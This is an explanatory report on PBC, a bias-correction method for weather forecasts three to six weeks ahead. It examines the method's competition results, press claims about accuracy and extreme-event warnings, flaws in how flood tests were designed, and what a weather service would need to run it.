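PBC was tested on the weather of 2016 to 2024, which its designers already knew when they chose its inputs and settings. Those choices could therefore suit the test years by accident, and daily retraining cannot remove this weakness. A live competition avoids it because nobody knows the weather in advance.

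ECMWF's AI Weather Quest is a competition of this kind. Each week, teams submit probabilities for the five ranges of temperature, pressure and rainfall across the globe in weeks 3 and 4. Once the weather is known, ECMWF scores the forecasts by RPSS, using a near-real-time version of ERA5, and ranks the teams over 13-week seasons. ECMWF says more than 45 teams from over 20 countries took part in the first year.

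MicroDuet, the winning entry from the PBC team MicroEnsemble, draws on two sets of forecasts: ECMWF corrected by PBC, and PoET corrected by PBC. To choose the mixture, Guan and colleagues checked which combination had scored best in 2024:

| Variable | What MicroDuet used |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Equal parts of PBC-corrected ECMWF and PBC-corrected PoET |
| Pressure | PBC-corrected PoET only |
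| Rainfall | PBC-corrected ECMWF only |

Any win by MicroDuet in temperature or pressure is therefore partly due to PoET. MicroDuet's rainfall forecasts used only the statistical correction, so they are the best live test of PBC itself.

In autumn 2025, MicroDuet came first for all three variables at both lead times. Thirty-five teams competed with 60 models, according to ECMWF's *SON Awards presentation* (2025). MicroDuet also beat ECMWF's own AI models and the debiased forecasts of six major centres: ECMWF and the national centres of the United States, Canada, Russia, South Korea and Japan.

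All six centres scored below climatology for rainfall that season. Averaging their forecasts brought the score above zero. MicroDuet's skill was 0.06 to 0.07, twice that of the averaged forecast in week 3 and three times in week 4. This was close to the 0.07 that PBC reached for rainfall in the nine-year test. A method that did well in that test because of lucky choices would usually do worse on new data, so the agreement is reassuring, although one season is only 13 weeks.

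In winter 2025–26, MicroDuet had the best average score across the three variables at both lead times. Among the entries from 37 teams, only MicroDuet beat the six-centre combination for every variable. LP, a team from the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, came second in week 3 and third in week 4, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026).

Few other entrants consistently beat even climatology. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Weather Quest* that five models had positive average skill at both lead times in autumn and seven in winter. They also compared the best system of each type with ECMWF's physics-based model over the 26 weeks. MicroDuet was significantly better for every variable and lead time. The best purely AI model and the best hybrid of AI and physics showed few significant improvements except for rainfall. Talib and colleagues conclude that the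 few systems that clearly beat the leading physics-based models still rely on those models for input.

Some of the people running the competition are also among those winning it. Joshua Talib, who co-wrote the PBC paper, belongs to ECMWF's leadership team for the Quest. With Loegel and colleagues, he also wrote *The AI Weather Quest* (2025), which introduced the competition when it began. Jakob Schloer of ECMWF co-wrote both the PBC paper and the 2026 analysis of the results. Soukayna Mouatadid, one of PBC's two lead authors, attended the August 2026 meeting of the Quest's advisory board as a member.

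This matters less because the scoring is public. ECMWF evaluates the entries internally but publishes all its evaluation scripts, and its *DJF Period evaluation completed* announces the release of all the winter forecasts so that outsiders can verify the scores. MicroDuet also beat ECMWF's own models in the competition.

Repeating the scoring exactly may still be difficult. The researchers say on *MicroEnsemble*, their team's page on ECMWF's competition website, that they lack access to the archive from which ECMWF takes its evaluation data. When they tried to rebuild the data from a public source, their version always differed "by a significant margin". Every team is scored against the same official data, so this gives MicroEnsemble no advantage, but outsiders checking the scores could have the same problem.

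The record after winter is less clear. For spring 2026, ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* names CMAandFDU (the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University), SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers who presented their work. MicroEnsemble, which had presented after both earlier seasons, is not among them. A likely reason is a problem with input data, which the team says on its competition page led it to submit "sub-optimal forecasts" that spring. The team lists better handling of corrupted and missing data as something to work on.

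The failure is weak evidence about the quality of the statistics behind PBC, but it would still matter to a weather service. PBC needs a new forecast and recent observations every time it runs, and a fault in either can spoil the correction even if the method is sound.

MicroEnsemble was again on the programme for the competition's annual awards event on 24 September 2026, along with CMAandFDU and a team called CLINT, according to ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest*. Being on the programme does not show how the team ranked in summer. Guan and colleagues report results only for autumn and winter, so the strong evidence from live forecasting covers half a year.

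### "Doubled" accuracy up to six weeks ahead

Winn writes that PBC "doubled forecasting accuracy" when applied to "a gold-standard forecasting model". This seems to merge two statements in the research. Guan and colleagues use "gold standard" for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but PBC doubled the skill of a different model, AIFS-SUBS. Compared with debiased ECMWF, the gains for temperature and pressure were 16 to 37%.

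MicroEnsemble makes the different claim that MicroDuet doubles the skill of debiased ECMWF. This is more plausible because MicroDuet includes PoET, and because debiased ECMWF's rainfall skill is around zero, which lowers its average over the three variables. But the claim is about the whole competition system, so a weather service that downloads PBC and applies it to ECMWF's forecasts should expect the smaller gains.

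"Accuracy" is also a poor substitute for "skill". When the skill of AIFS-SUBS rises from 0.03 to 0.06, its error falls from 97% to 94% of climatology's. Its skill doubles but its error shrinks by only about 3%, so the headline doesn't mean that forecasts are now right twice as often.

The competition gives another reason to doubt that PBC is the first method to beat climatology in this range. In autumn 2025, simply averaging the forecasts of six centres beat climatology even for rainfall, though by a smaller margin than MicroDuet did.

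Some meteorologists outside the project have been more enthusiastic than these figures warrant. *Boston Globe* meteorologist Ken Mahan wrote in November 2026 that the technique "signals a tremendous breakthrough in the accuracy of longer range forecasting", as quoted in MIT News' *Predicting the weather weeks in advance has always been a challenge*. Marshall Shepherd, a University of Georgia meteorologist who writes for *Forbes*, discussed PBC in October. MIT News' *A First Look At The U.S. Midterm Election Day Weather Forecast* summarises him as saying that it could extend predictability beyond two weeks.

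MIT's press office selected both pieces for its collection of news coverage, and neither extract includes a new test of the method. Calling PBC a "breakthrough" is defensible for rainfall, because it produced useful skill where six leading centres' forecasts had none. The temperature and pressure results look more like a solid improvement on forecasts that already worked to some extent.

The claim that PBC improves forecasts up to six weeks ahead has the least support. CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts up to 6 weeks* and Paul both put that figure in their headlines, and Paul's headline also describes the forecast as "reliable". The published tests skip the days between the two-week mark and day 19, and they end at day 32, about four and a half weeks ahead. Forecasters could apply PBC to weeks 5 and 6, but predictable signals generally weaken with time, so the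 gains in weeks 3 and 4 may not carry over. The competition won't settle this in its second year, because ECMWF is keeping the same two lead times.

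## Does it give earlier warning of heat waves and floods?

PBC improves the probabilities that forecasters can assign to an unusually wet, hot or cold week three to four weeks ahead. That can alert a region sooner, but it does not amount to predicting a flood or a heat wave. Guan and colleagues tested PBC's rainfall forecasts around known floods, but not whether it could predict the floods themselves, and they ran no comparable test for heat waves.

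### Extreme weeks

The general tests scored the whole spread of outcomes across five ranges. For extremes, Guan and colleagues ask a single yes-or-no question about each week and use the Brier skill score, or BSS. If p is the forecast probability of the event, and o is 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not, then:

Error = (p − o)²

BSS = 1 − (forecast's total error ÷ climatology's total error)

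Zero again means no better than climatology.

The definition of "extreme" changed between versions of the paper. In the April preprint, an extreme week was one in the top or bottom fifth of past weather for the time of year. A place has about ten top-fifth weeks a year, most of them harmless. By that definition, PBC's week-4 skill was 44 to 54% higher than debiased ECMWF's for temperature extremes and more than 100% higher for rainfall extremes. The rainfall gain looks less impressive given that debiased ECMWF had almost no rainfall skill in the general test.

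The later version uses the top and bottom 5% instead. A place has two or three weeks a year in each, so these weeks are still far more common than disasters. Over 2016 to 2024, PBC improved week-4 forecasts of such weeks in 96% of grid cells for rainfall, 90% for pressure and 85% for temperature, and it helped more than ECMWF's own correction did. The improvement is nearly as widespread as for ordinary weather, though the share of grid cells that improved fell most for temperature.

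Scores for rare events are hard to interpret because even good forecasts score low. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 weeks a 15% chance of rainfall in the top 5%, three times the usual chance, and 15 of those weeks are that wet. The probabilities were exactly right, but the Brier skill score (BSS) is only 0.07. If only five of the weeks are that wet, the BSS is −0.21, because the forecaster predicted triple the usual risk every week but very wet weeks were no more common than normal.

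A reliable forecast with a Brier skill score (BSS) of 0.05 typically shifts the chance of a one-in-twenty extreme week by about five percentage points from its usual 5%, so most of its probabilities lie between zero and 10%. Higher probabilities occur, but two to six weeks ahead, a forecaster will rarely be able to call an extreme week likely.

According to MIT News' *Forget the 10-Day Forecast*, Cohen told Gizmodo that "previous bias correction schemes actually made forecasts of extreme weather worse" and that PBC clearly improved them. In the general test, ECMWF's standard correction lowered skill only for rainfall, so his remark does not show that bias correction generally makes forecasts worse.

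### The flood test

Cohen also told Winn that PBC improves predictions of extreme events, "whether it's flooding or cold spells or something else". The evidence for flooding comes from a test using the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), an international catalogue that grades disasters green, orange or red by severity. The April preprint used 543 floods from 2022 to 2024 and scored forecasts of rainfall in the top 20%. The later version covers January 2016 to May 2026, with about 2,430 floods at each lead time, and scores forecasts of rainfall in the top 5%. Only 88 of those floods had an orange or red alert.

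For each flood, Guan and colleagues drew a box extending 10 degrees in every direction from the flood's central point. They scored the forecast probability of extreme rainfall in each grid cell of the box for the seven days beginning on the day the flood started.

Such a box is about 2,200 kilometres from north to south and has roughly 180 cells. One centred on Nairobi contains all of Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda and most of Tanzania. If the flood affected only one cell, that cell would contribute about half a percent of the score. PBC could therefore score well on a Nairobi flood by forecasting Tanzania's rain better, even if its forecast for Nairobi got worse.

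A large box is still defensible, because the catalogue gives only a single point for a flood that may have spread along hundreds of kilometres of river, and no forecast four weeks ahead can place a rain belt to within one cell. But using a large box means the comparison tests forecasts of regional rainfall during weeks when a flood began somewhere in the region.

A large river often floods only after days or weeks of rain upstream, so much of that rain may fall before the flood's start date, outside the seven days evaluated. A correct forecast of the earlier rain gets no credit here. The seven-day window suits flash floods much better because they follow the rain within hours.

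Flash floods pose a different problem because the storms that cause them are small. Near the equator, a grid cell covers nearly 28,000 square kilometres. If a cloudburst drops 100 millimetres of rain on 300 square kilometres of a city and its suburbs, it adds only about 1 millimetre to the cell's average for the week, so the cell's rainfall may be ordinary even though the city floods.

Flooding also depends on more than rainfall. The same 80 millimetres may soak into dry ground in one year and run straight into the rivers in another, when the soil is already full. River levels, snowmelt, dams, drainage and embankments matter too, and PBC doesn't account for any of them. Hydrological models do, but they generally need rainfall for each day across a river's catchment, and PBC produces only the odds that a week's total will fall within certain ranges.

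The flood result is probably less certain than the number of floods suggests. When one weather system floods three neighbouring countries in the same week, their boxes overlap and the test counts much of the same rain three times. For most of their other comparisons, Guan and colleagues used a statistical test that accounts for similarities between forecasts close together in time. For the floods, they resampled individual events, which treats each one as independent evidence. The 88 severe floods are the closest the paper comes to a test on disasters, but they are a small sample.

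### The forecaster's dilemma

A more basic problem is that the test includes only dates on which a flood happened, so it favors forecasts that exaggerate the risk. A forecaster who predicted a flood every week would have predicted every flood, and the test would not count the false alarms.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) and demonstrated it with a simulation. They generated 10,000 outcomes in which one third of the variation was predictable and the rest was noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast it exactly. Another always forecast the long-run average. A third, whom they called the extremist, always added 2.5 standard deviations to the first forecaster's value.

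| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst across all outcomes but the best on the highest 5% of them, ahead of a forecaster who used the available information perfectly. Lerch and colleagues write that when only catastrophes count, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". They add that the distortion is worst where there is little signal and much noise, which is a fair description of week-4 forecasts.

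Evaluating forecasts only when an extreme occurs is still a common mistake. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2026 that do this.

Guan and colleagues' flood test is better than that because it scores the whole box. Most cells in a flood box do not have an extreme week, and a forecast that raises the probability everywhere loses points in all of those cells. If, hypothetically, 12% of the cells in flood boxes had rainfall in the top twentieth, a forecaster who gave every cell a 50% chance would score −1.26.

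Even a milder exaggeration of the chance of a very wet week raises the score on the flood dates. A forecaster who knew nothing about the coming weather and gave every cell a 12% chance every week would score +0.04 on those dates. Across all dates, only 5% of weeks are that wet, and the same forecasts would score −0.10. A score of 0.04 is respectable this far ahead, but it comes entirely from how the dates were picked. The flood test therefore favours the wetter of two forecasts.

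The test over all dates from 2016 to 2024 shows that PBC does not improve its scores merely by predicting extremes too often. That test counted every false alarm, and PBC still improved rainfall forecasts for extreme weeks in nearly every cell. The flood test provides weaker evidence that the gains persist in the weeks when floods begin, but its scores do not measure how well PBC predicts floods.

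The difference between the two kinds of test can be large. In *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*, Fahad and Singh (2026) describe a system that uses machine learning to turn four runs of a US physics-based model into 90 forecasts of weekly rainfall and temperature, up to four weeks ahead. On 120 cases chosen because an extreme had occurred, the new forecasts were better than the original model's. On all dates, their BSS for top-twentieth rainfall was close to zero after the first week. The two results use different scores and baselines, so they can't be compared cleanly, but a reader who saw only the first would greatly overrate the system. Fahad and Singh label the two separately and conclude that their results do not support "calibrated operational rare-event probabilities".

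Single success stories are also weak evidence. MicroDuet's live forecast of 20 November 2025 predicted a severe cold outbreak in the eastern United States in mid-December, which the debiased ECMWF forecast missed. The team submitted the forecast before anyone knew the outcome, which makes it more impressive than a reconstruction. But the researchers chose the example afterwards, and one success doesn't show how often similar forecasts proved wrong. PoET also contributed to the result.

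*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) recommends a sounder way to focus on extremes, using scores that include every date but give more weight to errors around the thresholds that matter to users. A simple example is a BSS for the top twentieth, calculated over all dates. Lerch and colleagues also point out that sorting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the problem. For floods, that would mean listing the weeks in which PBC raised the forecast chance of extreme rain in a river basin above some level, then counting how many floods followed. An emergency manager would probably learn more from that count than from any skill score.

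### Heat waves

The evidence for heat comes from the all-dates test on weekly temperature. A top-twentieth week is very warm for the time of year, so the test counts a warm week in January as well as a dangerously hot one in July. Guan and colleagues did not repeat the flood exercise with a catalogue of heat waves.

The warming trend inflates this score too. If a region's weekly temperatures follow a bell curve and have risen by 0.3 standard deviations relative to the 20 years used to set the thresholds, nearly 9% of weeks now exceed the threshold that 5% used to exceed. Forecasting a 9% chance every week would then achieve a BSS of about 0.02.

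A weekly average also hides much of what makes heat dangerous. Three days averaging 32 °C followed by four at 23 °C give almost the same weekly figure as seven days at 27 °C. A five-day heat wave can span two calendar weeks, so that neither looks extreme. The average combines daytime and overnight temperatures, so it doesn't show whether the nights brought relief from the heat. It also leaves out humidity, which affects how well sweating cools people. Each grid cell measures about 167 kilometres from north to south, so it blends a city, where concrete and asphalt hold heat overnight, with the cooler farmland around it.

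Heat waves are probably easier to warn of than floods two to six weeks ahead. They often develop under high-pressure systems that stay in place for days or weeks and cover areas much larger than a grid cell, so averaging over a week and a wide area hides less of the event. Dry soil, which changes slowly, also strengthens them. Fahad and Singh cite research in which existing models showed a raised probability of the 2010 Russian heat wave up to three weeks ahead.

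The most detailed recent test stops just short of PBC's range. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models and three physics-based ones 10 to 15 days ahead, using six major hot spells from recent years. Extreme heat meant a temperature at least two standard deviations above normal for the place, date and hour. AIFS, ECMWF's medium-range AI model, correctly identified 17.7% of the extreme heat worldwide at 10 days ahead and 11.2% at 15 days. No other AI model did better, but ECMWF's physics-based model identified more.

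The US model correctly forecast even more of the extreme heat, about 37% at ten days ahead. But it also predicted roughly 40% more extreme heat than occurred, so part of its success came from forecasting heat too often, as in the forecaster's dilemma. The physics-based models still scored highest on a measure that corrects for lucky hits, but every model was only slightly better than chance.

A prediction of extreme heat was more useful as a sign of general warmth than of an extreme. In the regions hit by the six events, at least a fifth of the extremes predicted 15 days ahead came true, and there was generally at least an even chance that the temperature would be one standard deviation above normal. Both figures are higher because the regions were chosen for having had a heat wave. For individual cities, AIFS forecasts made two weeks ahead matched the first few days of Islamabad's heat in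 2022 but fell short of the peaks in Vancouver in 2021 and London in 2022. Decancq and colleagues conclude that current models cannot reliably anticipate "who will be exposed, where, and by how much".

These results do not apply directly to PBC, because Decancq and colleagues used one forecast from each model instead of an ensemble and checked temperatures at particular hours, which are much harder to forecast than the odds for a weekly average. But if hour-by-hour forecasts of a heat wave's peak are this weak after two weeks, there is no reason to expect a corrected week-4 forecast to provide that detail.

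One of their findings does favour PBC's approach. During the hot spells, assuming that current temperatures would persist worked better than assuming normal ones, because places that became extremely hot were often already warm two weeks earlier. Persistence++ can learn that kind of relationship from a cell's recent weather, though more than two weeks separate that weather from the target period.

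### Probabilities, outlooks and warnings

Much of the disagreement about whether PBC gives "earlier warning" comes from using one word for different things. With invented examples for western Kenya, they look like this:

| Product | Example | What a forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Raised probability | The chance of a one-in-twenty wet week in this grid cell is 12% instead of 5% | A corrected ensemble |
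| Outlook | Western Kenya has a higher risk than usual of very heavy rain in the second half of November | Several forecasts, the state of soils and rivers, and judgement |
| Warning | The Nzoia river is likely to flood Budalangi on Thursday | Rainfall forecasts for the next few days, river gauges and local flood maps |

PBC produces the raised probability that forecasters can use in an outlook, and a better probability should make a better outlook. A warning names a place, a time and a danger, and the published tests give no evidence that PBC can support a warning three or four weeks ahead. Gizmodo's headline for its interview with Cohen nevertheless refers to "Extreme Weather Warnings Up to 6 Weeks Out".

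The Christmas forecast that Snell describes is a typical outlook, covering most of Europe but no particular city or day. An outlook for extreme rain or heat would be no more specific. In the Kenyan example, the chance of an extreme week is more than twice the usual one but still only 12%, so people who treat an outlook as a warning will usually find that the extreme weather doesn't happen.

Outlooks can still come early enough to be useful. Guan and colleagues cite Kenya's disastrous floods of 2018, which seasonal forecasts failed to predict. Subseasonal rainfall forecasts, made years before PBC existed, gave a clear signal while there was time to prepare. Better-corrected probabilities might make such signals easier to recognise, but this flood was chosen because it was predictable, so it doesn't show how many others would be.

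Fahad and Singh report that both their system and the underlying physics-based model missed Pakistan's 2022 floods. Forecasts made two to six weeks ahead will miss some of the worst disasters, so an outlook that shows no raised risk doesn't rule out a disaster, and countries still need short-range warnings.

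## What does it take to run it?

PBC runs on an ordinary computer, and the data for the whole globe fit on a memory stick. The harder part is getting its inputs, which are a new subseasonal ensemble on the day it comes out and 20 years of hindcasts from the same model. A weather service can download both from a centre such as ECMWF or make its own with an AI model, but either way it depends on another organisation's supercomputer.

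### The code

Guan and colleagues describe the mouatadid/pbc repository as open-source code for PBC and the experiments in their paper. A researcher needs little more to check the published results. A weather service also needs a program that fetches new data every day, checks for missing or damaged files, and produces a map by a fixed hour. The team must have had something like this for the competition, where it submitted forecasts every week. But code written for one team's computers and data accounts rarely works elsewhere without changes, so a service will probably have to write some of this itself.

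An organisation should also read the licence before building on the code. Some open-source licences allow almost any use, while others require anyone who distributes a modified program to publish the changes. That requirement matters little to a public weather service that runs the code internally, but matters more to a company that wants to sell software based on it. A programmer could also implement the method from scratch using the preprint, which sets out the two algorithms in about a page.

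### Does it need a supercomputer?

MIT says PBC needs no supercomputer, a claim Sinclair reprints and Gizmodo repeats, but none of the three says what kind of computer is enough. Guan and colleagues call PBC "lightweight" and say it takes little computing compared with producing an ensemble, but their preprint doesn't specify the processor, memory or running time.

The size of the calculation supports the claim. Fitting the 116,160 small regressions for one variable and lead time from scratch takes roughly nine billion multiplications and additions. A laptop processor can do billions of these per second, so efficient code should finish in seconds. Three variables at two lead times should take a few minutes at most. The past forecast probabilities for one variable and lead time take up about a gigabyte of memory, and reading the data from disk would probably take longer than the arithmetic.

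The closest published timings are for the *Subseasonal Forecasting Toolkit*, the software from the team's previous project, adaptive bias correction. According to its documentation, installation took less than a minute on a 2021 MacBook Pro with 16 gigabytes of memory, and a demonstration that generated and scored four years of daily forecasts for the contiguous United States took seven minutes. The demonstration used uncorrected forecasts from the US government's model, so it shows that a laptop can handle this kind of data but not how long a correction takes.

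The researchers had more to compute than a weather service would, because they were testing the method. In the main test alone, they corrected forecasts for 939 weeks, three variables and two lead times, and retrained PBC for each date. That comes to 5,634 corrections, whereas a weather service needs six for each day's forecast.

### From download to map

Suppose a weather service wants to correct the ECMWF forecast issued on Thursday 3 December 2026 for week 3, which runs from 21 to 27 December. It needs three sets of data. The sizes below are estimates that assume global coverage, three variables, two lead times and weekly forecasts on the 1.5-degree grid.

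| Input | Where Guan and colleagues got it | What it contains | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ensemble | S2S database | 101 runs | 70 megabytes per forecast |
| Hindcasts | S2S database | 11 runs for each of 20 years, two start dates a week | 16 gigabytes for a year of start dates |
| Past weather | ERA5 | Daily values since 1979 | 6 gigabytes |

The S2S (Subseasonal to Seasonal) database is an archive of forecasts from many centres, hosted at ECMWF. Guan and colleagues downloaded its forecasts through the data library of the International Research Institute for Climate and Society, which already offered them as weekly values. ERA5 is free to use with acknowledgement and comes from the Climate Data Store of Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. It has hourly values on a much finer grid, so a user has to average it onto the forecast grid once and can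 then store the smaller version.

A service that forecasts only for its own country needs far less data. The 20 or so grid cells that cover Kenya would take up about 15 megabytes.

The program first counts how many of the ensemble's runs fall below each quintile threshold. It then does the same for the hindcasts, using the thresholds that applied for each hindcast's date. The thresholds for a hindcast of December 2006 come from the weather of 1986 to 2005, so the program needs about 40 years of ERA5 data to learn from 20 years of hindcasts.

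The program then uses ERA5 to look up what happened in each hindcast week, fits the two corrections and applies them to the new forecast. The result is four probabilities for each cell, which take up about half a megabyte for the whole globe. Standard mapping software can turn these into maps, such as one showing the chance of rainfall in the wettest fifth. Leaving the cells visible as blocks is better than smoothing them, because smooth contours suggest local detail that the forecast doesn't have.

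A weather service could retrain PBC monthly instead of for every forecast and lose very little. It has to retrain promptly only when the forecasting centre changes its model.

### Data that arrive too late

ERA5 is published too late to supply all the data a live forecast needs, a problem that did not arise in the tests on past years. When a service issues a forecast on 3 December for 21 to 27 December, Persistence++ uses 26 November to 2 December as its most recent week of weather. Copernicus publishes even the preliminary version of ERA5 about five days behind real time, so roughly the last four days of that week would be missing.

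The service could fill the gap with a forecasting centre's own estimates of recent weather, or refit the regressions to use a week that ended several days earlier. Refitting is probably safer, because it adjusts the regressions' weights to suit the older data, while a different dataset could add its own biases. The forecasts are unlikely to lose much accuracy. Observations also arrived late during the competition, and the team's live rainfall forecasts scored about as well as those in the nine-year test.

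A delay in the ensemble itself would be much worse. The S2S database is a research archive, and when it opened in 2015 it released forecasts three weeks after they were issued. With that delay, the forecast issued on 3 December would reach the weather service on 24 December, when the week it describes was nearly half over. Anyone planning a live service should check the archive's current delay. If it is more than a day or two, the archive is still useful for hindcasts and past forecasts, but the current ensemble has to come directly from a forecasting centre.

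In October 2025 ECMWF put its whole catalogue of real-time forecasts under an open licence, so users no longer pay for the right to use the data. It delivers a subset for free and charges for delivering the rest. The correction software is of little use to a weather service that can't get the forecast in time, so a service should find out before writing any code whether the free subset includes the subseasonal ensemble, how soon after issue the files arrive, and what daily delivery would cost.

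Because PBC works with any model, a service could also start from another centre's ensemble. The US government releases its forecasts for free in real time, and the *Subseasonal Forecasting Toolkit* already applies the earlier correction method to several American models. But Guan and colleagues did not test PBC on those ensembles, so a service would have to measure the gain itself. It would also often be starting from a weaker forecast than ECMWF's.

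### Running AIFS-SUBS instead

A weather service can also produce its own ensemble with AIFS-SUBS, a neural network from ECMWF. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF released the model's weights, the numbers set during training, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore run the model without training it. Snell reports that AIFS-SUBS matches the skill of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from week 2 to week 6.

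This route still needs a forecasting centre. AIFS-SUBS starts from two snapshots of the global atmosphere taken 24 hours apart, which are made by combining millions of observations with a physics-based model on a supercomputer. The AI model then forecasts one day at a time on a grid of about one degree. It takes 32 steps to reach the end of week 4, and Guan and colleagues used 100 runs for each forecast, or 3,200 steps in total.

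The hindcasts take more computing than the forecasts. For every forecast date, Guan and colleagues generated ten hindcast runs for each of the previous 20 years. That is 200 runs, twice as many as the forecast itself, and it came to 35,800 over their 179 dates in 2025. If each step took one second (an invented figure, since the real one depends on the user's hardware), the day's forecast would take 53 minutes and the year's hindcasts would take 13 days of continuous running. A service has to do most of that hindcast work only once for each ECMWF version it adopts.

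ECMWF has released a new version of its model since the PBC tests. It trained the earlier version, which Guan and colleagues used, on ERA5 alone. According to Snell, ECMWF first trained the new version on ERA5 for 1979 to 2015, then adjusted it using a mixture of ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses, which are its best estimates of the atmosphere at the time of each forecast. That should suit live use, because a live forecast has to start from an operational analysis. But the two versions may have different errors, so PBC won't necessarily double the skill of the new one.

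Two features of AIFS-SUBS could limit what PBC adds. Snell reports that the model's systematic biases are markedly smaller than those of the physics-based model, which leaves less for a bias correction to remove. The model was also trained on most of the years its hindcasts cover (15 of the 20 for the version in the PBC test). A neural network may do better on weather it was trained on, so the hindcasts may understate the errors in future forecasts. PBC still doubled the average skill in 2025, so the hindcasts were good enough for it to learn from.

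| | Download ECMWF's ensemble | Run AIFS-SUBS |
|---|---|---|
| The service needs each day | 101 finished runs | Two snapshots of the atmosphere |
| Work on its own computer | The correction only | 100 runs and the correction |
| Hindcasts | Download | Generate, about 200 runs per start date |
| Tests of PBC | 939 weeks in 2016–2024 | 179 dates in 2025, with an earlier version |
| Main risk | Delay or delivery charges | Hardware, and repeating the hindcasts after each upgrade |

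For most weather services, downloading a finished ensemble is the better choice because it takes less work and the evidence for PBC is much stronger. Running AIFS-SUBS makes sense for a service that can get starting conditions more quickly or cheaply than a finished ensemble, or that wants a second forecast for comparison. ECMWF runs AIFS-SUBS experimentally in real time and publishes the charts, so forecasters can see its outlook without running the model. However, applying PBC requires the underlying numbers, which the charts don't provide.

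### Can anyone rebuild the winning system?

Only part of MicroDuet, the competition winner, is easy to rebuild. Its rainfall forecast is ECMWF's forecast corrected by PBC, so a service that sets up the download route gets it with no further work.

Temperature and pressure need PoET as well. Guan and colleagues link to PoET's source code but do not mention a trained version for download in their preprint. The original PoET covered only the first two weeks, so they extended it to weekly averages, enlarged it and retrained it on ECMWF's hindcasts. A team repeating this would need the full set of S2S variables rather than the three in the table above, a graphics processor and someone experienced in training neural networks.

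Running MicroDuet takes a little less work than it appears to. Guan and colleagues trained one PoET network for temperature and pressure and another for rainfall, and MicroDuet doesn't use the rainfall network. A service that already runs PBC also has half of MicroDuet's temperature forecast.

### Forecast-in-a-Box

ECMWF is already testing whether a small weather service can run AI models on its own machines. *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026) describes a software package of the same name that runs pre-trained models on desktop-like computers. Malawi's Department of Climate Change and Meteorological Services is piloting the package with ECMWF and the Norwegian Meteorological Institute. The Malawian team runs a version of Bris, a Norwegian AI weather model, that the partners tuned for Africa.

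Anyone can download the package, which includes lightweight models for trying the system on a laptop, operational models from ECMWF, Norway and Finland, and some experimental ones. It can start the models from ECMWF's open data, and it has a built-in map viewer.

The pilot tests Bris rather than PBC, but the package looks like a reasonable way to run a subseasonal system. Users can add their own models and processing steps, and ECMWF built AIFS-SUBS with Anemoi, the same open-source framework used for the models in the package. Someone would still have to connect the parts, generate the hindcasts and add the correction.

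Remete says supercomputers remain central to producing the starting conditions and training the models. The pilot's history suggests that the computer is the smaller part of the effort. The Norwegian and Malawian institutes began working together in 2019, the first installation followed in 2025, and the developers redesigned the whole package in 2026. Lene Østvand, who manages the Norwegian institute's project in Malawi, expects to make more adjustments after the pilot.

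### Skills and upkeep

The *Subseasonal Forecasting Toolkit* shows roughly what skills are needed. Users install a Python package, set up a separate program to download data from Microsoft's cloud, choose where to store the files and type commands to run each stage. Correcting ECMWF's forecasts with the earlier method takes three stages. A meteorologist who writes scripts could do this, but one who works only with finished charts would need training or a colleague's help.

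The software also has to be kept working as Python and operating systems change. The toolkit's documentation lists tests on Python 3.7 and 3.9, macOS Monterey and CentOS 7, none of which is still supported by its developers. The package may well run on newer versions, but somebody has to test it and fix whatever breaks. A service that adopts PBC in 2026 should expect to repeat this work by the end of the decade.

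The forecasts change too. When ECMWF enlarged its ensemble from 51 runs to 101, a program that still divided by 51 would have produced probabilities almost twice as high as they should be. PBC caps its output at 100%, so the resulting map might have looked alarming but not obviously wrong. Somebody who knows the region's weather should check each map before it goes out, and the service should regularly score its forecasts against what happened.

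A service also needs a plan for days when data are missing. Even the method's inventors had an input-data problem, which spoiled MicroEnsemble's forecasts in spring 2026. If recent observations fail to arrive, the service can still use Debias++, which needs only the historical record and the new ensemble. The forecast would lose most of its advantage over ECMWF's own correction but would still be usable. If the ensemble is missing, there is nothing to correct, and the service can fall back on an older forecast, with its date clearly marked, or on climatology.

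Maintaining such a system would probably take part of one person's job, with a second person able to take over. Countries could share these staff, because a global correction takes little more to run than a national one. A single centre could run PBC each day and send every weather service the few numbers it needs.

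## How can weather services and emergency managers use it?

By early December 2026, no national weather service, forecasting centre or private company had announced that it was using PBC in its regular forecasts. Some may be testing it privately, since anyone can download the code. A service that already publishes outlooks for weeks 3 and 4 could replace one step in its process with PBC. Emergency managers would then get better probabilities without running any software.

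### Adoption so far

ECMWF has come closest to using the method. Two of its researchers co-wrote the paper, and it scored MicroDuet's forecasts in real time as part of its competition. But competition entries are separate from the forecasts that ECMWF supplies to national weather services. The Christmas map that Snell describes shows how far the new AIFS-SUBS forecast departs from the model's own hindcasts, which is a conventional comparison.

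Microsoft employs more of PBC's authors than any other organisation, and it has built subseasonal systems before. *An Ensemble of Data-Driven Weather Prediction Models for Operational Sub-Seasonal Forecasting* (Weyn, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an "operations-ready" set of five AI models that produced 100 thirty-day forecasts in under two hours on one graphics processor. Jonathan Weyn and Jeremy Berman worked on both that system and PBC. Microsoft could plausibly add PBC to its weather products, but it has not announced plans to do so.

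Berman now works at DTN, which Winn calls a data company. Private forecasters already sell similar forecasts. According to meteoblue's *World Climate Service*, meteoblue and Prescient Weather, an American firm serving energy markets, offer two-to-six-week forecasts that they calibrate with machine learning.

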